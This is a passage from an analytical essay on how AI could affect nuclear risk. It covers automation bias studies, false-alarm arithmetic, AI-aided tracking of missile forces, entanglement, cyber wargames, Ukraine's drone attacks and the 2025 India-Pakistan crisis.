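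Having to hurry is likely to change how leaders think. McDermott cites research on teams under time stress to argue that pressure pushes people away from slow, deliberate analysis and towards fast, intuitive judgement, in which feelings count for more than facts. Intuition often works well, but it improves with practice and feedback. Weather forecasters quickly learn whether it rained, whereas no leader has had that kind of practice with nuclear warnings.

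McDermott expects the problem to be worse under leaders with few institutional limits, who tend to choose advisers for loyalty and do not have to persuade anyone else. This seems plausible, but the evidence comes from general psychology. Researchers cannot recreate the fear of imminent destruction, and that fear might make some leaders more cautious.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

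People can trust machines too much or too little, and both mistakes have contributed to military accidents. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people, after their software misidentified the targets. These accidents involved automation bias. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Researchers call this mistake algorithm aversion.

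In an early experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. These participants did worse than those without an aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This fits the case of the Soviet missile crews, who had learned to check because their equipment was unreliable.

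*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at it. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. Participants were told either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

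Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, after adjusting for other differences. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed from the others in both time and visibility, so the result does not show the effect of time pressure alone.

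Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and it may have been reasonable for many participants. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. A missile-warning officer knows far more about the task, so the nine-country results are a weak guide to how often such an officer would accept a false alarm.

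In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues came closer to a military setting by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. When only trials with wrong AI advice were counted, and skill and other differences were adjusted for, the estimates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, but the level of testing made little difference to the public.

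This suggests that military training can reduce automation bias, but the two groups took the survey three years apart, and the study could not show that training caused the difference. Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion, though they acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer. Wrong answers in the survey also had no consequences, unlike dismissing a warning of a nuclear attack.

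### How advice can steer a formal decision

A leader with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons depends on others to report what is happening. Software may determine which sensor readings count as a possible attack and how certain the warning looks, and each person who passes the warning on may check only the previous step. When the leader hears that there is "high confidence" in an attack, nobody in the room may know the basis for it. The choice of options presented to the leader also matters, as Slovic and Lin's survey on bombing Iran showed.

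Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that language models make deference to machine advice more likely. Because the models write fluently, people may mistake their output for reasoned and even ethical judgement. Leaders may also be tempted to shift some of the responsibility for going to war onto the machine. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and leaders who distrust AI might defer less.

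Advice can also affect a crisis before the leader decides anything. In June 1980, a computer error led U.S. bomber crews to start their engines without an order from the president. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and put their own forces on alert, setting off a chain reaction. An official could not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". If AI made warnings faster and more persuasive, forces might take more of these precautions before anyone had found the mistake. In a crisis, the rival could mistake these precautions for preparations for an attack.

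### How AI could make false warnings less dangerous

AI could also have helped in several of these incidents. Agahi describes how it could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and combine the result with other sensor and intelligence data. In 1983, such software might have identified the signal as a reflection. In 1980, it might have detected that the messages did not match the sensor data, and in 1995 it could have connected the radar track with Norway's notice. Chatham House adds that AI can recognise patterns faster than people, which would give leaders more time to decide and to calm the crisis. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal errors even without AI. Scharre and Depp see both opportunities and risks in using AI in the nuclear chain of command.

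Ordinary engineering can do some of this. After 1983, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. Norway changed its notification procedures after 1995. But AI could handle a wider range of false alarms than engineers can anticipate, and even one extra minute would matter to a leader who has only five to decide.

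Better warning reduces the overall danger only if false alarms fall by a larger factor than people's willingness to act on them rises. In the invented example, false alarms become ten times rarer, while the chance that a calm-day alarm is real rises about five and a half times. If the willingness to launch rose as much as that chance, the total danger would still fall by almost half. The gain would be larger in a crisis, because people would already believe nearly every alarm. The calculation would fail if leaders acted only above some level of certainty, because hardly anyone would launch on a 9 per cent chance of attack, but a frightened leader might on a 50 per cent chance.

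The improvement would also have to hold during a crisis, which is the weakest part of the case. Nobody has data on real nuclear attacks, so, as Horowitz notes, developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. This matters less for recognising harmless events, because developers have plenty of real rocket tests, space launches and reflections to train it on. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia had been collecting data on such natural phenomena for more than 15 years.

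Sensor data would look different in wartime, because conventional missiles would be in the air, some sensors would be damaged, and the enemy would be trying to deceive the rest. Chatham House regards the gap between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Suppose wartime conditions raised the original system's false-alarm rate to one day in 100. If the chance of attack were also 1 in 100, an alarm would be real only half the time, but officers who relied on the peacetime record would still think it was 99 per cent certain to be real.

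Using AI to combine sensor data carries a similar risk. If a satellite reports a missile launch and radar detects nothing, the radar result is reassuring only if it can be right when the satellite is wrong. If one AI system interprets both sensors' data and shows operators a single answer, an error in that system could affect both readings. Operators would need to see what each sensor had detected separately, and governments would need to keep enough people trained to interpret those readings.

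Too little trust can also be harmful. Horowitz expects users of a new technology to trust it too much at first and then too little. In the second period, officers might ignore software that correctly classified an alarm as false. But he suggests that a little excess doubt could be useful in missile warning, as protection against automation bias.

Designers of a warning system can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the system will then miss more real attacks or report them later. A government that expects its submarines to survive can accept this, because it could still retaliate. One that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a reason to choose a more sensitive setting and accept more false alarms.

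## AI-enabled conventional weapons and the fear of losing a nuclear arsenal

A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack can make its warning system more sensitive, disperse the weapons, let junior commanders launch them, or fire first. AI could increase this fear even if it isn't used in nuclear systems, because it can help conventional forces find and destroy an enemy's missiles, submarines and command posts.

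### Why the fear is dangerous even when it is wrong

The mildest response is to disperse missile launchers, which are harder to hit once they leave their bases, though the move can look threatening. Delegating launch authority helps if the leaders may not survive, but it adds people who could launch by mistake or without permission. The political scientist Charles Glaser lists a higher chance of accidental and unauthorised Chinese attacks among the drawbacks of US efforts at damage limitation, which means destroying or intercepting enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm from a nuclear war.

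Striking first makes sense only if it would leave a country better off than waiting. Suppose a leader scores the harm from an enemy first strike as 100 and the harm from striking first as 90. Striking first then reduces expected harm only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 90 per cent. If both sides' weapons are so vulnerable that striking first would cut the harm to 40, any chance above 40 per cent is enough. Each side may also suspect that the other is making the same calculation, which raises its estimate of the chance of an attack.

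A first strike by a state with a few dozen nuclear weapons could not prevent devastating retaliation from a superpower. The state might instead use one or two weapons early, while it still has them, to shock the superpower into stopping a conventional campaign.

In all these cases, the leader's belief is what matters. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that the main change so far lies "less in proven disarmament capability than in altered perceptions of survivability". A rival cannot easily correct a mistaken fear, because proving that it cannot find the launchers would mean revealing how its sensors work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, though he acknowledges that the evidence is not yet sufficient to test this.

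### What AI adds to the search for nuclear forces

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains why a disarming strike has been nearly impossible. An attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and accurate enough to destroy every silo before the missiles inside can launch. AI could help most with finding the launchers and submarines.

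Satellites already take more pictures than people can examine. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe a commercial constellation of 21 satellites that photographs a given place about six times a day, with plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day. If the pictures were evenly spaced, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could travel 200 kilometres between them at the present rate and 40 kilometres at the planned maximum. Software can search such images for vehicles, and the US military has sponsored research on using such software to spot North Korean preparations for a missile launch. Nobody has shown publicly that AI can keep track of all of a country's launchers while that country tries to hide them.

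In a US Air Force experiment reported in 2021, target-recognition software worked well until researchers gave it data from a sensor at a different angle. It was then right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a 90 per cent success rate. Image recognition has improved since then, but a commander planning a disarming strike would still need to know how far to trust software that had never been used against that enemy.

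Launchers are also rare compared with the trucks and buses around them. Fetter and Sankaran note that software that mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 per cent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. For example, if 100 launchers were hidden among 100 million other vehicles, the software would wrongly flag 10,000 vehicles. A second, fully independent check with the same error rate would reduce those 10,000 to about one. Combining satellite images with radio intercepts and drone footage is therefore more threatening than better photographs alone. But a good decoy could fool several sensors at once, and researchers have found that images altered to deceive one AI model often deceive others too.

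For submarines, Horowitz describes sensors placed in advance at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and US Navy work on training AI to track vessels better than people do. But a submarine detected at such a passage could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square kilometres a day later if it moved through open water at 10 kilometres an hour. An ocean in which submarines cannot hide remains a projection, because there is no public evidence that any navy can continuously follow all of a major rival's missile submarines.

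Drones could follow a mobile launcher between satellite passes and guide a missile to it, or attack it as a swarm. To repeat the AI-assisted strikes on Iran against mobile nuclear missiles deep inside Russia or China, an attacker would have to keep drones flying for long periods in heavily defended airspace, which nobody has done.

An attacker could also try to block the launch order. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Pentagon discovered in the 1990s that intruders could have used an electronic back door to send launch orders to US missile submarines. It has since found serious weaknesses in newer systems, including the replacements it is building for its current submarines and land-based missiles. AI models can find flaws in ordinary software, and they might find some in nuclear networks too. But an attacker can rarely test a cyberattack on the real network in peacetime, and defenders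 can use the same models to repair their systems. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyberattacks would persuade a cautious government to start a nuclear war, though one that had already decided to strike might use them to improve its chances.

### Why large arsenals probably survive

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They want the United States to improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduces studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The studies suggest that US prospects for damage limitation against major powers are "poor and declining".

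The disagreement is partly about how well the defender would respond. In earlier work that the Belfer Center summarises, Glaser and Fetter argued that tracking China's mobile missiles would take a large constellation of radar satellites or an even larger one of small imaging satellites. They said China could defeat the radars by hiding its launchers, deploying decoys and attacking the satellites, if it operated its missile force effectively. Green and Long replied that in a long arms race, US damage limitation is far more technically plausible than Glaser and Fetter suggest.

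Some arithmetic supports Glaser's view for large arsenals. The table assumes that an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher and that success against one does not affect the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Arsenal of 20 launchers | Arsenal of 300 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 survive on average; 12% chance that none do | 30 survive on average; almost no chance that none do |
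| 99% | 0.2 survive on average; 82% chance that none do | 3 survive on average; 5% chance that none do |

Even at 99 per cent, an attacker would have to expect the larger arsenal to cause several nuclear explosions on its own territory. The same improvement in technology makes an attack on the smaller arsenal, which would otherwise be reckless, a risk that a desperate leader might consider. SIPRI likewise expects that large and varied arsenals will stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as North Korea's, may become more vulnerable.

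Having 300 launchers would offer little protection if one flaw in a command network could block orders to all of them. A mix of forces helps because a sensor that finds trucks does not find submarines, but only if those forces can receive orders through separate channels. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) treats dependence on a single AI system as a danger for similar reasons. It also argues that the risk depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. For instance, AI could help a defender design decoys or plan routes that avoid satellites.

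### One satellite, two missions

A government might also fear for its nuclear arsenal because of an attack with a different purpose. This can happen when nuclear and conventional forces share weapons, bases, sensors or command systems, which is called entanglement. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) focuses mainly on satellites, radars and communication links that serve both forces, because conventional weapons can increasingly reach them even when they are far from the fighting.

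US early-warning satellites, for example, detect both conventional and nuclear missiles and can alert missile defences. Suppose China disables several of them during a conventional war with the United States. The Chinese commander wants to help China's conventional missiles get past those defences, and sees this as a limited step that kills nobody and leaves US nuclear weapons alone. The US president, however, learns that the country has lost part of its earliest warning of a nuclear attack and cannot be sure why.

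Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls this an "incidental attack", because the damage to the nuclear system is a by-product. The 2018 article describes three ways that such an attack could lead to escalation. First, the target may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate. Second, it may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Third, in the "damage-limitation window", the target still expects to be able to retaliate, but may escalate because it fears it will otherwise lose the information it needs to limit the damage from a later nuclear attack.

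AI could make incidental attacks more likely. The faster software can turn satellite data into targets for conventional weapons, the more an enemy gains by destroying the satellite. Planning software that ranks communication links by military value might recommend attacking one that also carries nuclear orders, if that role is missing from its data. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* adds that limited or reversible attacks on command systems are tempting early in a crisis because they bring a military advantage and the public does not see them.

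Acton thinks simply teaching officials about the problem would reduce the danger, since they might then hesitate before attacking such equipment, or before assuming the worst after losing some. Software could also help by warning planners that a target may have a nuclear role. But it would need accurate information about the enemy's command system, which is a closely guarded secret.

### Wargames with a flaw in nuclear command

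The usual argument is that the vulnerable side will be tempted to shoot first. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included officials, military officers, academics and students. Of the players, 71 per cent were American and about 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the milder scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed a border region. In the more severe one, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time. The second learned that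 the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The third had an exploit and also learned that the neighbour had one, while the fourth had no exploit and learned of none.

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the severe one, 21 per cent of the teams that had only the exploit chose a nuclear attack, as did 11 per cent of those that had it and were also vulnerable, but no team without the exploit did. Most teams that had the exploit used it in the severe scenario, and a little over 30 per cent of the teams without it included it in their plans anyway.

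The vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious, some because they doubted that their own weapons would work. None of the written plans gave fear about the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. But some teams responded by delegating launch authority or automating retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its command system, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded, so a cyberattack meant to prevent a nuclear launch could have caused one.

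These results suggest that an attacker's confidence may be more dangerous than a defender's fear, at least at first. Many teams with the exploit saw it as a chance to disarm the neighbour and planned to use it alongside air strikes or other attacks. But the evidence is limited. The 115 teams were split into four groups, so the percentages for nuclear use represent only a handful of teams. The teams faced no live opponent and did not have to bear the consequences of their decisions, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. The games did not involve AI, but they are relevant because AI might give a government similar confidence, as the Air Force software could have done with its stated success rate of 90 per cent.

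### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Since 2024, Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. In May 2024, its drones targeted early-warning radars near Armavir and Orsk. Ukrainian officials said Russia used such radars to monitor Ukrainian military activity, while US officials worried that Moscow would see the attacks as a threat to its nuclear warning system. Acton had described this kind of disagreement.

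In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones close to several air bases in Russia, after smuggling them into the country in trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Some of the aircraft hit were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons but that Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

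AI played a supporting role. Human operators flew the drones remotely, and the security service said AI helped some drones continue along planned routes after they lost their signal. This may have led to more hits, but the raid's success depended mainly on smuggling and surprise. Parked bombers and large radars are visible in ordinary satellite images, so the attacks did not test whether AI can find hidden weapons.

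Russia had published a new nuclear doctrine in November 2024, after the attacks on the radars. SIPRI notes that the doctrine put more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as a condition for nuclear use and explicitly included drones. One condition is reliable information about a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border. Another, kept from earlier doctrine, is an attack on critical facilities that would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. A strict reading would not have covered the Spider's Web raid, because the drones took off inside Russia and most of the nuclear forces were left intact. Even when its conditions are met, the doctrine permits nuclear use but does not require it.

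The Kremlin has not explained why it did not use nuclear weapons, but there are several likely reasons. Russia still had its silo-based missiles, mobile launchers and submarines, which carry most of its long-range nuclear warheads. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the raid could not have been the start of a nuclear first strike. Nuclear use would also have risked war with NATO and angered China and India, whose trade Russia needs. Russia could also respond without nuclear weapons, and on 6 June it launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukraine, which the Russian defence ministry described as retaliation.

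The case is good evidence that a state can lose nuclear-capable aircraft and suffer damage to its warning system without using nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence of how a country with 30 warheads would respond to an attack by a nuclear-armed enemy. It also does not prove that the attacks were safe. If five such attacks had each carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, there would still have been a 77 per cent chance of no retaliation.

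### China's build-up and its rival explanations

Fear of losing its arsenal can also lead a state to expand it over several years. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. In 2021, independent researchers using commercial satellite images found that China was building large new fields of missile silos. SIPRI thinks the build-up is probably due in part to concern about advanced US conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

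CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* finds support for this in Chinese writings, which consistently stress the need for forces that could survive a comprehensive nuclear first strike. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first makes survivability especially important, because its threat to retaliate is credible only if enough weapons would be left. CSIS illustrates the concern with recent attacks on strategic forces.

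The silos fit this explanation less well. CSIS calls them a poor choice for surviving a disarming strike, since an enemy knows where they are without AI. Their number could still make such a strike harder. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 300 silos would need 600, or nearly 40 per cent of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States. China could also launch the missiles on warning.

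China may also be expanding its arsenal to get missiles through US missile defences, to discourage Washington from intervening in a regional war, or to match its status as a great power. Most of these motives predate the recent advances in AI, as does the worry about precise conventional weapons. China would probably have expanded its arsenal without AI, although the prospect of better tracking may have strengthened the case.

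The expansion could make a crisis safer in one respect, because a Chinese leader who was sure he could retaliate would have less reason to hurry. But US planners may want more weapons to target the new silos, which could revive China's fear of losing its arsenal, the fear the silos were meant to reduce. If China also relies on launch on warning to protect the silos, it will also face the danger of false alarms.

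## How regional rivalries change what AI does

In February 2009, a British and a French submarine, both armed with nuclear missiles, collided underwater in the Atlantic. Nobody feared a war, but if one of the submarines had been Russian, the two governments would have had to ask whether the collision was an attack on a second-strike force.

If the enabler claim is right, AI errors should also do far more harm between hostile states than between friendly ones. A few recent cases offer a rough test.

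### What differs between regions

The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald classify nuclear crises by how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) applies their framework to South Asia. A crisis is least likely to turn nuclear when the incentive is weak and control is good, although leaders may then feel free to fight a limited war. Accidents and misread signals become the main danger when control is poor, while a strong incentive may lead a leader to use nuclear weapons deliberately. The worst crises combine a strong incentive with poor control.

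AI can affect both features. Better tracking of a rival's missile launchers gives the rival a reason to use them before losing them, while faster targeting and fabricated evidence make events harder to control. How much this matters depends on local conditions. A small arsenal is easier to destroy, and a short missile flight leaves less time to check a warning. A hotline helps only if the other side answers. Allies can calm a crisis or widen it, and an angry public can make it politically risky for a leader to wait for better information.

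The table compares four regions. The flight time to Islamabad comes from an article republished by the Indian disarmament group CNDP.

| Region | Missile flight time | Nuclear forces and doctrine | Crisis communication | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 5 to 10 minutes from India to Islamabad | Arsenals of similar size; India pledges no first use, Pakistan does not | Military hotline | India and Pakistan, often with US mediation |
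| Taiwan Strait | Minutes to Taiwan, about 30 to the US mainland | About 600 Chinese warheads, 3,700 American; only China pledges no first use | Military and political lines, which China has sometimes left unanswered | China, Taiwan, the United States and perhaps Japan |
| Korea | Minutes to Seoul, about 30 to the US mainland | Small northern arsenal against the American one; neither side rules out first use | Very little | The two Koreas and the United States, with Russia backing the North |
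| Russia and NATO | About 30 minutes between Russia and the United States, less within Europe | Thousands of warheads on each side; neither rules out first use | Long-established lines between Moscow and Washington | Russia and 32 allies, three of them nuclear-armed |

South Asia provides the best evidence because India and Pakistan have recently had both a serious military accident during a calm period and several days of fighting.

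### India's accidental missile launch in 2022

On 9 March 2022, India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). The missile hit no military target and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. India later dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, so human error was at least part of the cause, and nothing suggests that AI played a role.

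India did not issue an explanation until 11 March, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. South Asian Voices cites media reports that India never used the military hotline. Pakistan's military spokesman still described the missile as "certainly unarmed" and did not accuse India of firing it on purpose, according to a commentary from the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

Other Pakistanis were less sure. The national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, publicly asked whether the launch had been "something more intentional". An essay from CISS, the Islamabad research institute, later speculated that India had wanted to test Pakistan's reactions. But the government did not have to settle the question before responding. One missile had landed and no others followed, so Pakistan could complain and wait for an answer. Waiting was also easier because the missile was unarmed and hit no one.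 If it had hit a crowded building, Pakistan's leaders would have found it much harder to wait.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring them. Pakistan denied it and called the attack a "false flag", meaning India had staged it or let it happen as a pretext. On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps.

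The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that India then used cruise missiles against Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India, each for the first time, and that both countries attacked with drones. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

Each government thought it was showing restraint. India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first day and called its strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistanis saw missiles land deep in Punjab, the country's heartland, and their forces probably shot down several Indian aircraft.

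That night, drones flew at Indian towns and bases. India believed it was retaliating when it struck Pakistani air-defence radars the next morning, but because Pakistan's military had denied sending the drones, many Pakistanis saw a new, unprovoked attack. Pakistan's military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". This was one of the clearest misperceptions of the crisis, and Pakistan's denial had caused much of it.

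The most dangerous moment came early on 10 May, when India hit Nur Khan air base near Islamabad and at least ten other sites. The base is just over a mile from the organisation that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could have read it as a threat to destroy its nuclear command. Later that morning, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal. Within about three hours, the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

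### What AI and fabricated evidence did

India used AI in Operation Sindoor. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had been in charge of the army's information systems, says AI sped up finding and striking targets, with a "human in the loop". One application combined electronic intelligence using a model trained on about 26 years of data, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). Another application predicted the weather for long-range artillery.

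Sahni also said the software could pinpoint a gun or missile unit along the border with 94 per cent accuracy, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. This figure, which comes from the army that built the software, is for locating targets. The Pakistani researchers Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, take it to mean that one strike in seventeen might have been wrong. A wrong location could lead to a wrong strike if nobody checked it, but the figure doesn't measure how many strikes were wrong.

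AI may have made little difference to the riskiest decision, India's strike on Nur Khan. The air base is large and has been in the same place for decades, so India did not need machine learning to find it. India's leaders chose a target close to Pakistan's capital because they wanted to send a message.

Fabricated evidence was widespread. McClafferty describes fake recordings in which Indian officials apologised to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceded defeat. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found coordinated campaigns on both sides, video-game footage presented as real air strikes, and major Indian television channels broadcasting unverified claims as breaking news. Nazir and Imtiaz report that an AI-generated recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert also circulated.

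According to The Tribune (2026), a SIPRI paper concluded that the conflict, with its AI-generated disinformation, could have "easily spiralled" into a longer confrontation and possibly a nuclear clash. That is a judgement about what might have happened, and the Stimson Center's chronology attributes no military decision to a fake. The chronology also describes a false rumour that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, based on ambiguous footage and stories of radiation leaks. This rumour, perhaps the most alarming, did not depend on AI, since at least one of the videos came from another war.

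### What stopped the fighting

On 8 May, the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after what CNN described as alarming intelligence, Vance phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of dramatic escalation. The content of that intelligence is not public. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, then passed messages between the Indian and Pakistani governments.

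Pakistan's director of military operations first called his Indian counterpart over the hotline at 9.15 am Indian time on 10 May 2025, but the Indian officer did not pick up, reportedly because he was in a meeting. They agreed on a ceasefire that afternoon. Nazir and Imtiaz write that the two countries have no crisis hotline "worthy of the name", which seems too harsh, since the two officers used this one to agree on the ceasefire. But India's silence in 2022 and the missed call in 2025 show that a hotline helps only when both sides are willing to use it.

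Both governments could also claim victory at home. India had shown that it could strike across Pakistan, and Pakistan had shot down Indian aircraft and fired back. If either had faced an obvious defeat, the ceasefire might have been harder to reach.

### Whether tension made the difference

McClafferty argues that an accidental missile launch like the one in 2022 could have looked like a deliberate attack in May 2025 and prompted immediate retaliation. This is convincing because India was firing BrahMos missiles on purpose by then, so Pakistan would have had little reason to treat another one as a mistake.

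But this argument applies to any error, whether or not AI causes it. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing crises with and without AI, and calm periods with and without it. The 2022 accident happened in a calm period and didn't involve AI, while the 2025 fighting was a crisis that did, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the crisis.

Two other cases provide a little more evidence. During the 2019 India-Pakistan crisis, Indian air defences mistakenly shot down one of India's own helicopters. This was before either army is known to have used AI in this way, so tension was clearly already producing dangerous errors. The closest case of an AI error outside a crisis is the chatbot-assisted report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026. Officials caught the mistake, as the enabler claim would predict, but only just in time.

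The fighting in 2025 went further than in 2019, but India's decisions explain this more simply than AI does. India had retaliated more forcefully after each major attack since 2016, and its leaders chose to do so again in 2025. Tension is also clearly not enough to cause nuclear use. In 2025, two hostile nuclear-armed states bombed each other with missiles and drones while fakes circulated, but they stopped after four days.

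### How Indian and Pakistani analysts see the danger

Pakistani analysts often start with India's conventional strength. CISS describes a scenario in which Indian AI recommends strikes on Pakistani command posts during an offensive in Kashmir. The AI selects a headquarters closely connected to Pakistan's nuclear communications, and Pakistan concludes that India is trying to disable its forces before a larger invasion. Pakistan might then use short-range nuclear weapons against the advancing army.

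India's strike on Nur Khan in 2025 somewhat resembled this scenario. People chose the target, and Pakistan had reason to fear for its nuclear command but responded with conventional weapons and diplomacy. This suggests that a single mistaken strike might not be enough to trigger nuclear use. In the CISS scenario, however, an Indian army is also crossing the border, which India carefully avoided that year.

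Another CISS essay warns that Pakistan might assume an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead, although India has not said the missile has a nuclear role. A third CISS essay suggests that the next crisis could begin with a fake video, because AI can produce fakes faster than governments can check them. Nazir and Imtiaz are concerned that if AI war games repeatedly recommend a pre-emptive strike, officers may come to see that option as normal and bring the assumption into a real crisis.

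Manpreet Sethi, writing from an Indian perspective in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, warns that AI could help an enemy find nuclear weapons, break the encryption that protects nuclear communications or fabricate a nuclear threat. AI could also shorten the time available for calming a crisis and give a state an exaggerated sense of its own advantage.

Analysts in both countries worry about decision time and want people to keep control, but they differ mostly on where the danger begins. The Pakistani essays focus on Indian tools and decisions, while Sethi describes mistakes that any nuclear-armed state could make. This difference is unsurprising because India has larger conventional forces and Pakistan has more reason to fear losing a conventional war. Sethi's warning about exaggerated advantage also applies to India and partly matches the Pakistani concern. These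 few essays cannot represent opinion in either country.

### Why nuclear deterrence can encourage smaller wars

If nuclear weapons make a major war unthinkable, leaders may decide that a small one is safe. This is the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1961. A government that believes its rival would never risk nuclear war over a border raid has less reason to avoid the raid. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes India's expanding military responses as an example.

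*Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) describes two ways to understand the paradox. In the "red-line" model, fear of nuclear war keeps small conflicts small. In the "brinkmanship" model, small conflicts can always get out of control, and states start them partly because this danger puts pressure on the enemy. Both models predict frequent small conflicts, but only the brinkmanship model predicts that they carry a serious risk of nuclear war.

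The May 2025 conflict remained conventional, as the red-line model would predict, but one conflict that ended safely is weak evidence about a small risk. McClafferty found that both sides believed they could control escalation, which encouraged them to take greater risks. Many Pakistani experts reject the idea that India and Pakistan can safely fight a conventional war, because Pakistan's nuclear policy is meant to convince India that they cannot. Modi, by contrast, called India's response the "new normal".

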